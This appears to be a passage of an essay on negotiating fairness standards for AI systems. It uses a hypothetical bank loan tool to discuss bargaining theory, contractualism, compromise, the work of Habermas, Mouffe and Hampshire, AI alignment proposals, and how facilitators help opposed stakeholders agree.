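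If the bank accepted the 10-point limit only because it feared a discrimination suit, the limit is a modus vivendi. An American bank in that position would have had much less reason to keep its promise once the CFPB had dropped disparate impact. If its managers instead thought it wrong to turn away good payers at such unequal rates, they would keep the limit anyway. Self-interest may still be a more stable basis for agreement than Rawls allowed. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, proposes revising Rawls's view that self-interested reasoning cannot lead people to restrain themselves or cooperate. A bank that expects to face the same campaigners for the next twenty years might well honour a bargain it could get away with breaking.

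The parties could agree on the limit without settling any large question of justice. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. People may want to protect endangered species for nature's own sake, for stable ecosystems or for future medicines, and all of them can support the same law. Similarly, the bank may want the limit because it is losing good customers, the applicants' group because it values equality, and the debt adviser because people the bank refuses may turn to more expensive lenders. They need to agree only on the limit and a modest reason for it, such as that a bank should try not to refuse people who would repay. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, recommends that people who are divided by an abstraction move to something more particular.

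Agreement can also be incomplete when people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein observes that many people favour racial equality but are divided on affirmative action. Legislators have set up regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "reasonable" or "feasible" and leaving others to work out what that means. A bank's promise to lend fairly similarly leaves open what fairness requires, and the developer who sets the cut-off may end up deciding. People may also agree on a mid-level principle, such as a ban on age discrimination, but disagree about both what justifies it and whether a 10-point gap violates it.

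Sunstein says Rawls is mainly interested in people who disagree about particular cases but can agree on abstract principles, while his own idea starts from people who can settle a case despite disagreeing about principles. Sunstein's kind of agreement is easier to reach for stakeholders who have an afternoon to discuss a loan tool, but it gives them less guidance later. If the bank wants to use the tool for mortgages next year, the parties will have to argue again, because they never settled why 10 points was acceptable.

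### Two readings of "acceptable to all"

The phrase "acceptable to all" could describe any of these agreements. It can mean that each party prefers the deal to no deal, which might be called the fallback reading. It can also have a justification reading, that each party could accept the reasons for the deal, given that the others have interests and reasons too.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version of the justification reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains his view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". It contrasts this with an older view, descended from Hobbes, in which people seek the best bargain for themselves and offer justifications only when it helps them get what they want. Scanlon thinks people want to be able to justify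 themselves to others for its own sake.

To apply Scanlon's test, a person compares the burdens that each possible principle would place on individuals. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs one good payer £1,000, and the bank could prevent it by charging 1,000 other borrowers £2 each. Someone who adds up gains and losses would object, because the charges total £2,000. Under Scanlon's test, nobody may object on behalf of a group, and no single borrower's £2 loss is as serious as the £1,000 loss, so the charge goes ahead. Many people find this result attractive when each borrower loses only £2, but less so as the number of borrowers charged grows. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists the treatment of groups of different sizes among the standard objections to Scanlon's view.

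How a principle imposes a burden can matter as well as how large the burden is. A racist rule and a lottery might lead to the same number of refused loans, but a person refused because of race can object that the rule denies them respect.

Suikkanen notes that critics also call the test redundant. If a rule can reasonably be rejected because it is cruel or insulting, the cruelty or insult seems to be what makes it wrong, and its rejectability adds nothing. Even if the critics are right, the test is still useful in negotiation because it requires each party to offer reasons that the others could accept. But it doesn't identify those reasons, so the bank and the applicants' group may disagree about what is reasonable just as they disagreed about metrics.

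### How fallbacks change a bargain

Nash's theory of bargaining shows how far apart the two readings can be. Let the bank and the applicants' group divide 100 points, which stand for everything they could gain by agreeing. If the bank gets x and the group gets y, and their fallbacks are a and b, the theory selects the division that makes this product as large as possible:

(x − a) × (y − b)

Each bracket is what one party gains over its fallback. Because x and y add up to 100, the product is largest when the two gains are equal. So each party receives its fallback plus half of what is left after subtracting both fallbacks from 100. With fallbacks of zero, they get 50 each. If the bank can secure 40 points without a deal and the group can secure none, 60 points remain to share, so the bank gets 70 and the group 30. The product is then 30 × 30, or 900. An even split would give the bank a gain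 of 10 and the group 50, for a product of 500.

| Bank's fallback | Applicants' fallback | Gain to each | Bank gets | Applicants get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | −20 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

Nash derived this formula from conditions that a solution should meet, assuming two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. No other available deal may be better for both people. If the options look the same from both sides, the two must do equally well. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway must not change their choice, and the units used to measure each person's satisfaction must not affect the result. Nash proved that only the division with the largest product of gains meets all these conditions.

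The equal gains in the table depend on each extra point being worth the same to a party, however many it already has. Suppose instead that each extra point matters less to the applicants' group than the one before, with its satisfaction rising as the square root of its share. With both fallbacks at zero, the formula gives the group about 33 points and the bank about 67. The group gets less because it prefers a small, safe gain to holding out for a large one.

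Nash also assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A bank can, because it alone decides whom to refuse. The last row of the table shows what happens if the bank can credibly threaten to stop lending to anyone under 25, which would leave that group 20 points worse off than it is now and the bank no worse off. The group's share falls to 20, but its gain over its new fallback is 40 points, up from 30 before the threat. A party can therefore gain more from an agreement because the other side has made the alternative worse.

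### Whether the larger share is justified

Every row in the table is acceptable to both parties on the fallback reading, since both do better than they would without a deal. Whether the 70–30 split is also acceptable on the justification reading depends on where the bank's 40 points come from. If they represent money the bank could earn by lending elsewhere, the applicants' group might accept that a lender who supplies the capital should not lose by agreeing. If they come from continuing to run the disputed tool, younger applicants could reasonably reject a principle that gives them less because the bank can keep doing what they object to.

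Rawls raised this problem of "threat advantage" against using Nash's theory as a model of justice. He also objected that there is more than one formula for dividing the gains, so people would first have to agree on one. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to rescue the theory by having the parties settle their fallbacks as rights before they bargain, so that their power is equal. A law that gave every refused applicant a human review, whether or not the parties reached a deal, would be a step in that direction. If the review was worth 20 points to the applicants' group, this better fallback alone would reduce the bank's share from 70 to 60, as in the third row.

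The best reasons can also support an agreement that one party would refuse. Suppose they favour giving the group 65 points and the bank 35, perhaps because past refusals left younger applicants with most to lose. The bank would still refuse, because it can get 40 by walking away. An equal split has no special standing here either, because it is right for parties who are alike in every way that matters, and a bank is very different from a 22-year-old looking for a first loan.

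### Principled and rotten compromise

A party makes a principled compromise when it concedes something for a moral reason, such as respect for people who disagree with it, and not only because it cannot get more. Margalit finds the idea in the Talmud, which describes people who could win in court but compromise for the sake of peace, acknowledging the force of a rival's claim. A bank would be making such a compromise if it could hold out for 70 points but settled for 60 because it accepted that younger applicants have a real grievance.

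A party also doesn't have to call the result just. The applicants' group may believe that any gap in wrongful refusals is an injustice and still prefer a gap of 10 points to one of 21. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) discusses "dirty" compromises, which people ought to make despite the moral wrong they involve. If the 10-point limit is one of these, the group can sign it and still say that the remaining gap wrongs people. Baume and Papadopoulos (2022) answer the view that compromise always betrays principle by arguing that most objections to compromise in democratic politics are weaker than they look, though not all can be answered.

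Margalit's outer limit on acceptable compromise is the rotten compromise, which establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. By humiliation he means treating people as less than human. The victims are usually not parties to the deal, so all the parties may be content with it. His main test case is the bargain over slavery that made the United States Constitution possible, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808. The framers might have believed in good faith that a union would help to end slavery. Margalit thinks this could justify the bargain only if they could also expect slavery to end within about a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the lives of people suffering now for the sake of future people.

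Margalit allows a rotten compromise only when it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. A reviewer in Commonweal points out that he regards some inhuman regimes as worse than others, and compromise with Stalin as more acceptable than compromise with Hitler, which fits awkwardly with a ban that is supposed to hold in all circumstances.

An unfair lending rule is far from this limit, and stakeholders who call every concession on a threshold rotten will find it hard to agree on anything. An agreement on a system that picked out members of a persecuted minority for detention would be rotten, even if the police, the developer and a regulator all accepted its error rate and that rate was the same for every group.

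## The argument that fairness must be negotiated, and objections to it

Curto and Comim argue that no one interpretation of fairness is right for every AI system, so the people a system affects have to agree on one for that system. On this view, a bank's managers would have to negotiate over a loan tool instead of simply following the law, hiring an expert or choosing the metric they think best. Several philosophers whose work bears on this argument accept part of it and reject the rest.

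### Where the claim comes from

Curto and Comim state the claim most briefly in a table of risks near the end of their paper. They write that tensions among stakeholders "are bound to arise" because "fairness is not achieved in effortless ways", and that the development team should therefore help stakeholders reach agreements that all of them can accept. For the remark about effort, they cite *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* by Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020).

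Sloane and colleagues made a different point, that partnerships and justice "do not scale in frictionless ways" and need constant maintenance. Technology companies want to sell a product in new markets without extra costs in each one. But a model trained on data from one group needs correcting when a company uses it on another, and users often do that work by supplying more information or putting up with errors. If a bank designed its tool with borrowers in Leeds and then sold it to a lender in Lagos, the friction would come from having to build the partnership again, even if the bank and the borrowers in Leeds had never disagreed.

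Sloane and colleagues do not say that participation should end in agreement either. They trace participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Some later practitioners have sought consensus, while others have valued friction and dissent. Sloane and colleagues mainly warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a decision look legitimate. They also doubt that for-profit companies can produce machine learning systems that are genuinely just.

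Curto and Comim respond to this doubt by saying that they aim only for an agreement that the stakeholders in one system find acceptable, not for universally fair results. Their paper thus adds to the one it cites the ideas that stakeholders will conflict with each other and that the process should end in terms acceptable to all of them. Both ideas need support of their own, and Curto and Comim had not yet tested the process on a real project when the paper came out.

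### The argument step by step

Curto and Comim do not set out a formal argument, but their paper contains the materials for this one:

1. No single interpretation of fairness fits every system.
2. The interpretations conflict in practice.
3. No one party may settle the conflict alone.
4. The parties can reason their way to an agreement.
5. Stakeholders should therefore decide by agreement what counts as fair for a given system, and should expect conflict on the way.

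The conclusion that fairness must be negotiated does not quite follow, because parties who may not decide alone could decide together by majority vote. The conclusion follows only if every affected person has a claim to a decision they can accept. That is plausible for an applicant who could lose a home, but less plausible for a rival lender who might lose a few customers, though the rival is also a stakeholder if the tool affects it.

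The mathematics of error rates supports the second premise, although Curto and Comim overstate it. They list several mathematical approaches to fairness, including demographic parity, equalized odds and randomisation, and call them mutually incompatible. A bank that refused 20% of applicants by lottery would satisfy all three, because on average it would refuse 20% of each age group and, within each group, 20% of the good payers and 20% of the defaulters. But the lottery would not help the bank identify who was likely to repay. The serious conflicts arise when groups have different base rates and the tool has to predict outcomes, which is the usual situation in lending.

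### Whether there is a right answer

Disagreement alone does not show that a question about fairness has no right answer. People disagreed about slavery for centuries, and it was wrong throughout. Agreement can be mistaken too. In *Justice Is Conflict*, the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire (1996) recalls that in the England of his childhood, a domestic servant who quarrelled with her employer and was denied a reference had no hope of another job. People generally saw no injustice in this at the time, so a meeting of servants and employers in 1925 might well have agreed to leave things as they were.

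The first premise is also ambiguous. It could mean that the right interpretation varies from one system to the next, as the right drug varies from patient to patient. A specialist might then be able to find the right interpretation for each system, and nobody would need to negotiate. The argument needs the stronger claim that no interpretation is uniquely right even for a single loan tool.

Curto and Comim's evidence mostly supports the weaker claim. They follow the political philosopher Iris Marion Young in holding that interpretations of fairness carry assumptions from the society that produced them. They also describe how a recruitment app might give priority to people from worse-off areas if its designers followed Rawls's theory of distributive justice, but would favour members of groups that face discrimination if they followed a theory centred on group identity. However, two theories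 can lead to different apps without both being right.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, come closer to defending the stronger claim in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), which is about how AI systems should behave among people with different values. They question the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. People who accept the axiom will tend to see disagreement as an uncorrected mistake. Leibo and colleagues compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They choose to do without it, partly because some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. For example, cultures differ over whether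 fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank.

This evidence concerns whether people will come to agree, but a question can have a right answer even if they never do. Leibo and colleagues go further and largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, arguing that communities also have different norms about what counts as good evidence. Rejecting it would be awkward in talks about a loan tool. If the applicants' group says that the bank's records undercount good payers, it means that the records are wrong, whatever standards of evidence the bank prefers. Leibo and colleagues still distinguish disputes that better information might settle from those that come from incompatible values, and this is the distinction the parties need.

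It would be easier to defend the more cautious premise that, even if there is a right answer, nobody can prove it to everyone else before the bank has to choose a cut-off. After years of debate among specialists, that is hard to deny. But this premise gives agreement a more modest role, since the parties would be looking for the right answer, or for a way to manage without it, rather than creating it.

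### Who has the authority to decide

The experiments on self-serving judgement are a good reason not to let the bank or the applicants' group decide alone. But a judge or a legislature is not a party to the dispute, and either might have the authority to settle it.

Curto and Comim accept that the law comes first. Stakeholders may question a law and press for changes, but an agreement should not justify breaking it. Curto and Comim also require the outcome to pass two minimum tests, demographic parity and "negative dominance". In their example of negative dominance, Black applicants should not make up most of the people an employer rejects.

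Stakeholders may not want these tests. Nobody in *I think this is fair* chose demographic parity, for example. A group like that could agree unanimously on another metric and still fail to satisfy Curto and Comim. The two tests can also conflict, and somebody would then have to decide which mattered more. If 700 of 1,000 applicants are Black and the employer rejects 10% of every group, it meets demographic parity, but 70 of the 100 people it rejects are Black.

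Elected bodies can bind lenders who would never agree to negotiate, and they answer to far more people than a bank does. But they tend to write laws in general terms that leave the threshold open, and officials can withdraw a legal test, as the change to American lending rules shows. Some decision subjects, such as migrants, may have no vote. Hampshire adds that popular support does not make a bad policy better. He values democracy because it protects minorities, who must get a proper hearing.

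Experts can calculate how many good payers each cut-off would exclude, but they need more than that calculation to decide how to weigh those refusals against unpaid debts. They may also know less than applicants do about how a refusal affects someone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that people most affected by a harm tend to be better informed about it. They also warn that if most paid annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a system that learns to follow the majority's judgements will almost certainly cause harm. So even someone who wants experts to decide has a reason to ask them to listen to applicants first.

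The third premise is therefore reasonable if it applies only to interested parties and only within limits set by law. That still leaves a lot to negotiate, because a bank can comply with the law using many combinations of features, thresholds and remedies, and someone has to choose among them.

### Whether the parties can reason their way to agreement

For the fourth premise, Curto and Comim rely on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They write that stakeholders may have different values but all share the capacity for communicative reasoning, which roughly means settling a matter by exchanging reasons rather than by threats or deception. This capacity matters in discourse ethics, Habermas's theory of morality, because the theory's central principle is that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in a practical discussion (Habermas 1998).

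Habermas begins his case for actual discussion by criticizing Kant, who he thinks assumed that each of us can judge a rule alone, by imagining ourselves in everyone else's position. That might work among people who lead similar lives. A salaried bank manager can picture receiving a refusal letter, but may have little idea what it means to a delivery driver whose income changes every week. In a society with many ways of life, each person has to test the rule from their own point of view.

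The discussion must meet demanding conditions. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, takes a list of them from Seyla Benhabib, a follower of Habermas. Everyone must have the same chance to speak and ask questions. Anyone may challenge the topic or the rules of the discussion. People left out can claim a place by showing that the proposed norm affects them. If the bank invites applicants to discuss thresholds but refuses to discuss whether it should use the tool, it breaks the condition that anyone may challenge the topic. Habermas treats these conditions as an ideal that real discussions can approach but are unlikely to meet fully.

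Habermas's theory gives Curto and Comim less support than they suggest. It concerns what everyone affected could agree to under good conditions, so an agreement signed by three representatives does not satisfy it. Mouffe reports that Habermas also came to accept that some conflicts between interest groups over distribution can only end in compromise. How much profit the bank should give up to cover extra defaults looks like such a conflict. Whether a refused applicant should receive an explanation looks more like a moral question, on which reasoning might lead everyone to the same answer. Talks about a loan tool will usually involve both, and the parties may waste time if they expect reasoning to produce a consensus on how to divide the costs.

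Curto and Comim also quote three other philosophers. Adela Cortina, whose view is close to theirs, describes fairness as an agreement that people could discover through dialogue if others really took them into account. Young writes that reflection on justice begins with hearing and heeding a call, and Jean-François Lyotard describes a "game of the just" in which the important thing is to listen. The passages from Young and Lyotard support listening to people more than requiring their agreement, since a bank could listen carefully to applicants and then make a decision they reject.

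Young's work helps explain why the hearing should come early. She criticises the ideal of impartiality for supporting a "mechanical interpretation of fairness" that suppresses differences between people. Curto and Comim think the usual fairness metrics fit that description. If applicants talk about irregular work or caring for relatives before anyone selects a metric, the parties may notice differences that an age column in the data would not show.

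### Conflict that does not end

Mouffe denies that people can reach a rational consensus that excludes nobody. To end a discussion, someone must make a decision that rules out other possibilities, and power helps to determine which ones. She thinks the obstacles to ideal discussion are built into communication itself, whereas Habermas regards them as practical. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she argues that people need shared ways of life and many shared judgements before they can follow a procedure together. Before two people can use a procedure to measure creditworthiness, for example, they must already agree in their judgements of many borrowers. The same shared ways of life also prevent people from reasoning with perfect impartiality.

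Mouffe calls her alternative "agonistic pluralism". It aims to turn enemies into adversaries, people who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. One may eventually adopt the other's view, but she sees this as more like a conversion than rational persuasion. They can also compromise, though she regards compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". She worries that too much emphasis on consensus makes people lose interest in politics or turn to movements that democratic institutions cannot contain.

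On this view, the parties who settle on a 10-point limit for the loan tool should record who still objects and set a date to reopen the question. Curto and Comim's process allows for this, since they want teams to repeat it whenever they revise a system and to reconsider the agreed objectives as society becomes more critically aware. A bank could do much the same things whether it followed their advice or Mouffe's, but it would treat the remaining objectors differently. A team that expects consensus may think the objectors have not yet understood the reasons, while Mouffe would expect some of them to understand the reasons and still object.

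Mouffe's account makes it harder to say why one settlement is better than another. If every consensus depends on power, that is true both of a limit the parties agree on after sharing all their evidence and of a limit the bank imposes. She wants forms of power that are "more compatible with democratic values", but people need some standard to identify them. She may also underrate how much preparation and argument can help people agree. In Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments, students who first listed the weaknesses in their own case reached agreement far more often. But those students were arguing over money, while Mouffe's claim is about conflicts of value.

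Hampshire also regards conflict as permanent, but he offers a standard. He argues that people's ideas of a just distribution or punishment will always vary with their moral outlooks, but that almost every society recognises the need for fair procedures to resolve disputes. A fair procedure requires a hearing for each side and an institution, such as a court or parliament, with recognised rules of argument. He compares Pushkin, who died in a duel, with Christopher Marlowe, who died in a pub brawl. Hampshire says people have always felt the difference, because a duel has rules that deny both sides an unfair advantage. The particular rules are accidents of history, and people can fight over them too.

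Such procedures often produce a winner and a loser. A fair hearing would let the applicants' group put its case against the loan tool, but it would not give the group a veto. Hampshire expects people with strong convictions to call many results "a shabby compromise", but he thinks they can respect a process while detesting its outcome. He agrees with Curto and Comim that conflict is normal and that every side must be heard, but his idea of justice does not require everyone to accept the result.

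Hampshire argues that even someone who does not care about fair hearings should grant one, because we all weigh arguments for and against in our own minds, a habit we learn from public argument, and so reason commits us to hearing both sides. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* (the Latin means "hear the other side") contends that he fails to give this principle a universal foundation. It proposes deriving the principle from an idea of procedural equality that everyone in a conflict of values could endorse.

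The bank example shows the problem with Hampshire's answer. The risk committee could carefully weigh the case for younger applicants without ever inviting one to speak. This would not be irrational, but it would fail to treat the applicants as equals in the dispute. Habermas's criticism of Kant gives another reason to invite them, since a committee that imagines their case may get it wrong.

Neither Mouffe nor Hampshire rules out an agreement about a single loan tool. People can agree on a threshold while continuing to disagree about equality. Mouffe and Hampshire object to the hope that an agreement will end the conflict, and to the assumption that anyone who rejects it must be unreasonable.

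### Whether agreement makes a decision fair

Suppose the bank, the applicants' group and the debt adviser agree on a 10-point limit. Their agreement might make the limit fair, or it might only be evidence that the limit is fair. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice that help separate these possibilities.

| Kind | Independent standard for a fair result? | Does the procedure guarantee a fair result? | Example |
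|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | Yes, if people follow it properly | A fair lottery |

A trial has a known right result, which is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but it is imperfect because even a careful court makes mistakes. In a lottery, by contrast, nobody deserves to win before the draw, and whoever wins fairly is entitled to the prize.

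Negotiation cannot be a case of perfect procedural justice, since people can agree to unfair terms. If it is a case of pure procedural justice, a limit of 5 or 15 points would have been just as fair had the parties agreed on it, and nothing they learned later could show that they had been wrong, as long as they had followed the procedure. That is difficult to believe. If the number of borrowers in serious debt unexpectedly doubled after a year, most people would say that the parties had made a mistake, as a jury can, and should reconsider the limit.

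Curto and Comim seem to hold both views. They come close to pure procedural justice when they say they want acceptable agreements rather than universally fair results. But they also warn that participation does not prevent discriminatory outcomes, and their two minimum tests are independent standards.

The two views can be combined. Independent standards, such as a law against discrimination, could rule out some agreements and leave a range within which nobody can show that one answer is fairer than another. If those standards excluded any gap above 12 points, and nobody could show that 8 was fairer than 10, then 10 might be the fair limit only because the parties chose it. This holds only if the procedure was fair, which it would not be if the bank concealed its error rates or threatened to stop lending to anyone under 25.

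When an independent standard of fairness exists, agreement is evidence that the terms meet it, but the evidence is weaker the more readily people accept unfair terms. Suppose a proposed limit has a 50% chance of being fair. If stakeholders accept fair limits 80% of the time and unfair ones 40% of the time, perhaps because they are rushed or do not understand the figures, their acceptance raises that chance to 67% (80 out of 120). If clearer information and private interviews reduce their acceptance of unfair limits to 10%, accepting a limit raises the chance that it is fair to 89% (80 out of 90). A false consensus is poor evidence because people would have agreed whether or not the terms were fair.

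Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish the procedures a system uses to combine people's preferences from the standards that make its behaviour right. They treat expressed preferences as information about what people care about. A bank that treated a set of signatures as its goal would be confusing the procedure with the standard.

Agreement can also give people a reason to comply with a decision they still think is unfair. Hampshire would "sadly follow the democratic rules" when he lost, unless the chosen policy was overwhelmingly evil. The applicants' group could likewise keep a promise not to campaign against the 10-point limit for a year. Its agreement would let the bank and the group plan for the year ahead, but it would not make the limit fair or show that it is fair.

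### Negotiated standards in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as people want or as they should, have a larger version of the same problem. They have to decide whose wishes a system should follow when people want different things. One traditional answer is to combine everybody's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that its defenders often appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the AI system have preferences that satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the value it places on an outcome x must be a weighted sum of the values that each person places on it:

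U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The result can depend on the weights. Suppose the bank gives the current loan tool a value of 10 and the 10-point limit a value of 4, while the applicants' group gives them 0 and 5. With equal weights, the current tool wins by 10 to 9. If the group's values count double, the limit wins by 14 to 10. Harsanyi argued for equal weights because a person who did not know who they would turn out to be should consider every position equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people may be unable to rank some options even for themselves, and that comparing satisfaction between people requires a moral justification that utility theory does not provide.

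They propose that people negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. An assistant would avoid harmful language, for example, and a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. The parties would not have to rank every possible outcome or trust a single developer to be benevolent. They could discuss general requirements without settling every detail of how the system works. The proposal closely resembles Curto and Comim's idea of fairness for a specific system, but it applies to AI in general.

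Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two accounts of a fair agreement. On the thinner account, an agreement may be fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position, under rules that treat them symmetrically. The thicker account applies Scanlon's test to the goals developers give a system. They lean towards the thicker account, and add that the standards should also be legitimate when AI systems exercise power over people.

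The paper suggests that if stakeholders do not agree, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This makes sense for small gaps in an existing agreement, because people cannot meet about every unforeseen case. It is riskier as a replacement for negotiation. If the bank's developer estimates what younger applicants would accept, one party is again deciding for the others, using the kind of solitary imagination that Habermas distrusted.

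Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that people who disagree can often use separate AI systems, provided that these do little harm to others. A loan tool does not meet that condition, because it harms the applicants it wrongly refuses. For systems that cause substantial harm, the authors hope that the parties will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. They argue that people will agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes.

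Leibo and colleagues rely less on agreement. They want AI systems to take account of their setting, communities to shape the norms of the systems they use, and developers to keep adapting systems as those norms change. They would spread authority among users, companies and regulators. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they ask, "How can we live together?" They think courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold societies together, and that people can keep to these arrangements without sharing values.

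However, living together is a different goal from being fair. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an arrangement can be stable because people think it legitimate, because powerful groups benefit from it, because the state enforces it or simply because it is old. A lending system that refused one group too often could last for decades for any of these reasons. Sometimes fairness requires people to override an arrangement that many of their neighbours prefer. One of the paper's examples of coercion is the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States after *Brown v. Board of Education*. If desegregation had needed the consent of everyone it affected, many schools would probably have stayed segregated.

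## How facilitators help opposed parties reach an agreement

A facilitator runs the process of seeking agreement but does not decide for the parties. Parties often need one because unfacilitated meetings favour some people over others. Community At Work's *Facilitator's Guide to Participatory Decision-Making* (2007) describes discussions in which the quickest thinkers and most articulate speakers get the most time, people hear questions as accusations, and those who reach an agreement assume they are all thinking the same thing.

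Mediators and consultants developed most of these techniques for other kinds of dispute, and the evidence for them comes mainly from practitioners' experience. The loan negotiation used to illustrate them here is hypothetical.

### Finding the parties and meeting them

The facilitator first works out who has a stake in the decision. Organisations tend to list the people they already deal with, such as funders and customers, and miss those who never chose to deal with them. The *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide for organisations that develop AI from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, suggests starting with the people a system affects most and working outwards. Its questions include who cannot easily avoid being affected and whose help the project needs. Young applicants with irregular incomes are among those who cannot easily avoid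 the loan tool. The bank also needs the help of its loan officers, who would have to carry out any promise of human review.

This step fails if a representative does not speak for the group. ECNL and SocietyInside accept stand-ins such as charities, researchers and family members when the group's members are hard to reach. But an officer of a students' union might know little about young delivery drivers, so the facilitator should ask how she will consult them and report their answers.

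The facilitator then meets each party privately, beginning with the weaker ones. Kaner (2014), in *Facilitative Listening Skills*, observes that people take an idea more seriously when the speaker puts it in an acceptable style. In a meeting at a bank, that probably means using a spreadsheet. The facilitator could spend an afternoon explaining false-positive rates to the applicants' group and helping its members turn their experiences into claims that the bank can check. In private, the members can also say what they would be afraid to say in front of the bank.

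ECNL and SocietyInside advise organisations to pay participants for their time and travel, offer childcare, and let participants help design the briefing materials, because those materials can be biased too. The bank may see this as coaching the other side. The facilitator can reduce that suspicion by offering the bank a private meeting as well and telling everyone in advance what the private meetings are for.

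### Settling the rules and the facts

ECNL and SocietyInside tell organisers to state in advance any limits on what participants can change, so that people can decide whether to take part. If the bank has ruled out dropping the tool, the invitation should say so. In a pilot that ECNL ran with the city of Amsterdam in 2023 and 2024, residents discussed "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. They valued knowing how much influence they had.

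The parties also need a rule for when they have reached agreement, because otherwise the person in charge can declare it whenever it suits them. Love (2021) advises teams to decide beforehand what counts as agreement and what they will do if support is lukewarm or ambiguous. In the loan talks, the rule might be that the bank, the applicants' group and the debt adviser must all agree, and that serious reservations lead to one more round of discussion.

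Next, the parties put together one set of facts. In the example with 1,000 applicants in each age group, the tool flags 750 people, of whom 450 would default and 300 would repay. Everyone should have these figures in the same table before arguing about the 300. The parties should also write down what they mean by "fair". *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) tried out a method for finding fairness problems in organisations, and its focus groups recommended requiring analysts to state which interpretation of fairness they had adopted.

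Parties can begin negotiating while they are still agreeing on definitions. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how 13 AI practitioners from seven organisations would adapt a general fairness checklist to their own projects. Adapting it could help a team develop a shared language, but it also led to arguments about values and tensions over who owned the process. If a facilitator treats the choice of definitions as a formality, the bank's analysts may settle much of the dispute before the first meeting.

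Fact-finding can also become a way to delay. The bank holds nearly all the data and can always propose another study while it goes on using the tool. A deadline helps, as does a statistician whom both sides trust. The parties can list any facts they still dispute and design the agreement to produce the missing evidence.

### From demands to options

In *Getting to Yes* (1981), the negotiation specialists Roger Fisher and William Ury distinguish a party's position (what it demands) from its interests (why it demands it). At Camp David in 1978, Egypt and Israel both demanded territory in the Sinai. Egypt cared mainly about sovereignty and Israel about security, so they could agree to return the land to Egypt and keep large parts of it demilitarised.

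In the loan talks, the bank demands that the cut-off stay the same because it fears losses. The applicants' group demands equal false-positive rates because the bank is refusing loans to young people who would repay. The debt adviser opposes any relaxation because she meets people with debts they cannot pay. Their demands conflict, but none of them benefits when the bank turns away someone who would have repaid. The facilitator can help them notice this by asking each to list the weaknesses in its own case. In Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments, listing weaknesses made agreement much more likely.

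Some demands have no further interest behind them. If an applicant believes that no machine should score people, asking what he really wants treats his principle as something to trade. The facilitator should record his objection as stated, not turn it into a preference about thresholds.

The parties then look for options that would serve several interests at once, which is often uncomfortable. After a period of divergent thinking, most groups enter what Kaner (2014), in *Facilitating in the Groan Zone*, calls the "Groan Zone". The person in charge may feel pressure to end the discussion by announcing a decision. A facilitator can keep the group from settling too early by asking everyone to work out what each option would do before anyone defends one.

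Suppose somebody proposes that loan officers review flagged applications before the bank refuses them. Assume that the officers clear half of the wrongly flagged people whose cases they see, and nobody who would default. Assume also that if applicants have to request a review, half of the wrongly flagged older people do so but only a quarter of the younger ones.

| Option | Older good payers refused | Younger good payers refused | Gap |
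|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool as it is | 12.5% | 33.3% | 20.8 points |
| Review on request | 9.4% | 29.2% | 19.8 points |
| Review everyone flagged | 6.25% | 16.7% | 10.4 points |
| Review only younger people flagged | 12.5% | 16.7% | 4.2 points |

Review on request barely narrows the gap. Younger good payers go from being 2.7 times as likely as older ones to be refused to 3.1 times as likely, because the people who know to ask get most of the benefit. Reviewing only younger applicants leaves the smallest gap, but an older person who was wrongly refused could fairly complain that the bank denied her a review because of her age. The parties therefore decide to work on a review of all 750 flagged applicants.

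### One draft and a test of support

If each side writes its own proposal, people tend to defend their wording and attack the other side's. Fisher and Ury recommend that the mediator instead write a single text, ask each side what is wrong with it, and revise it until further criticism no longer improves it. The American mediators at Camp David used this method and went through about 23 drafts in 13 days.

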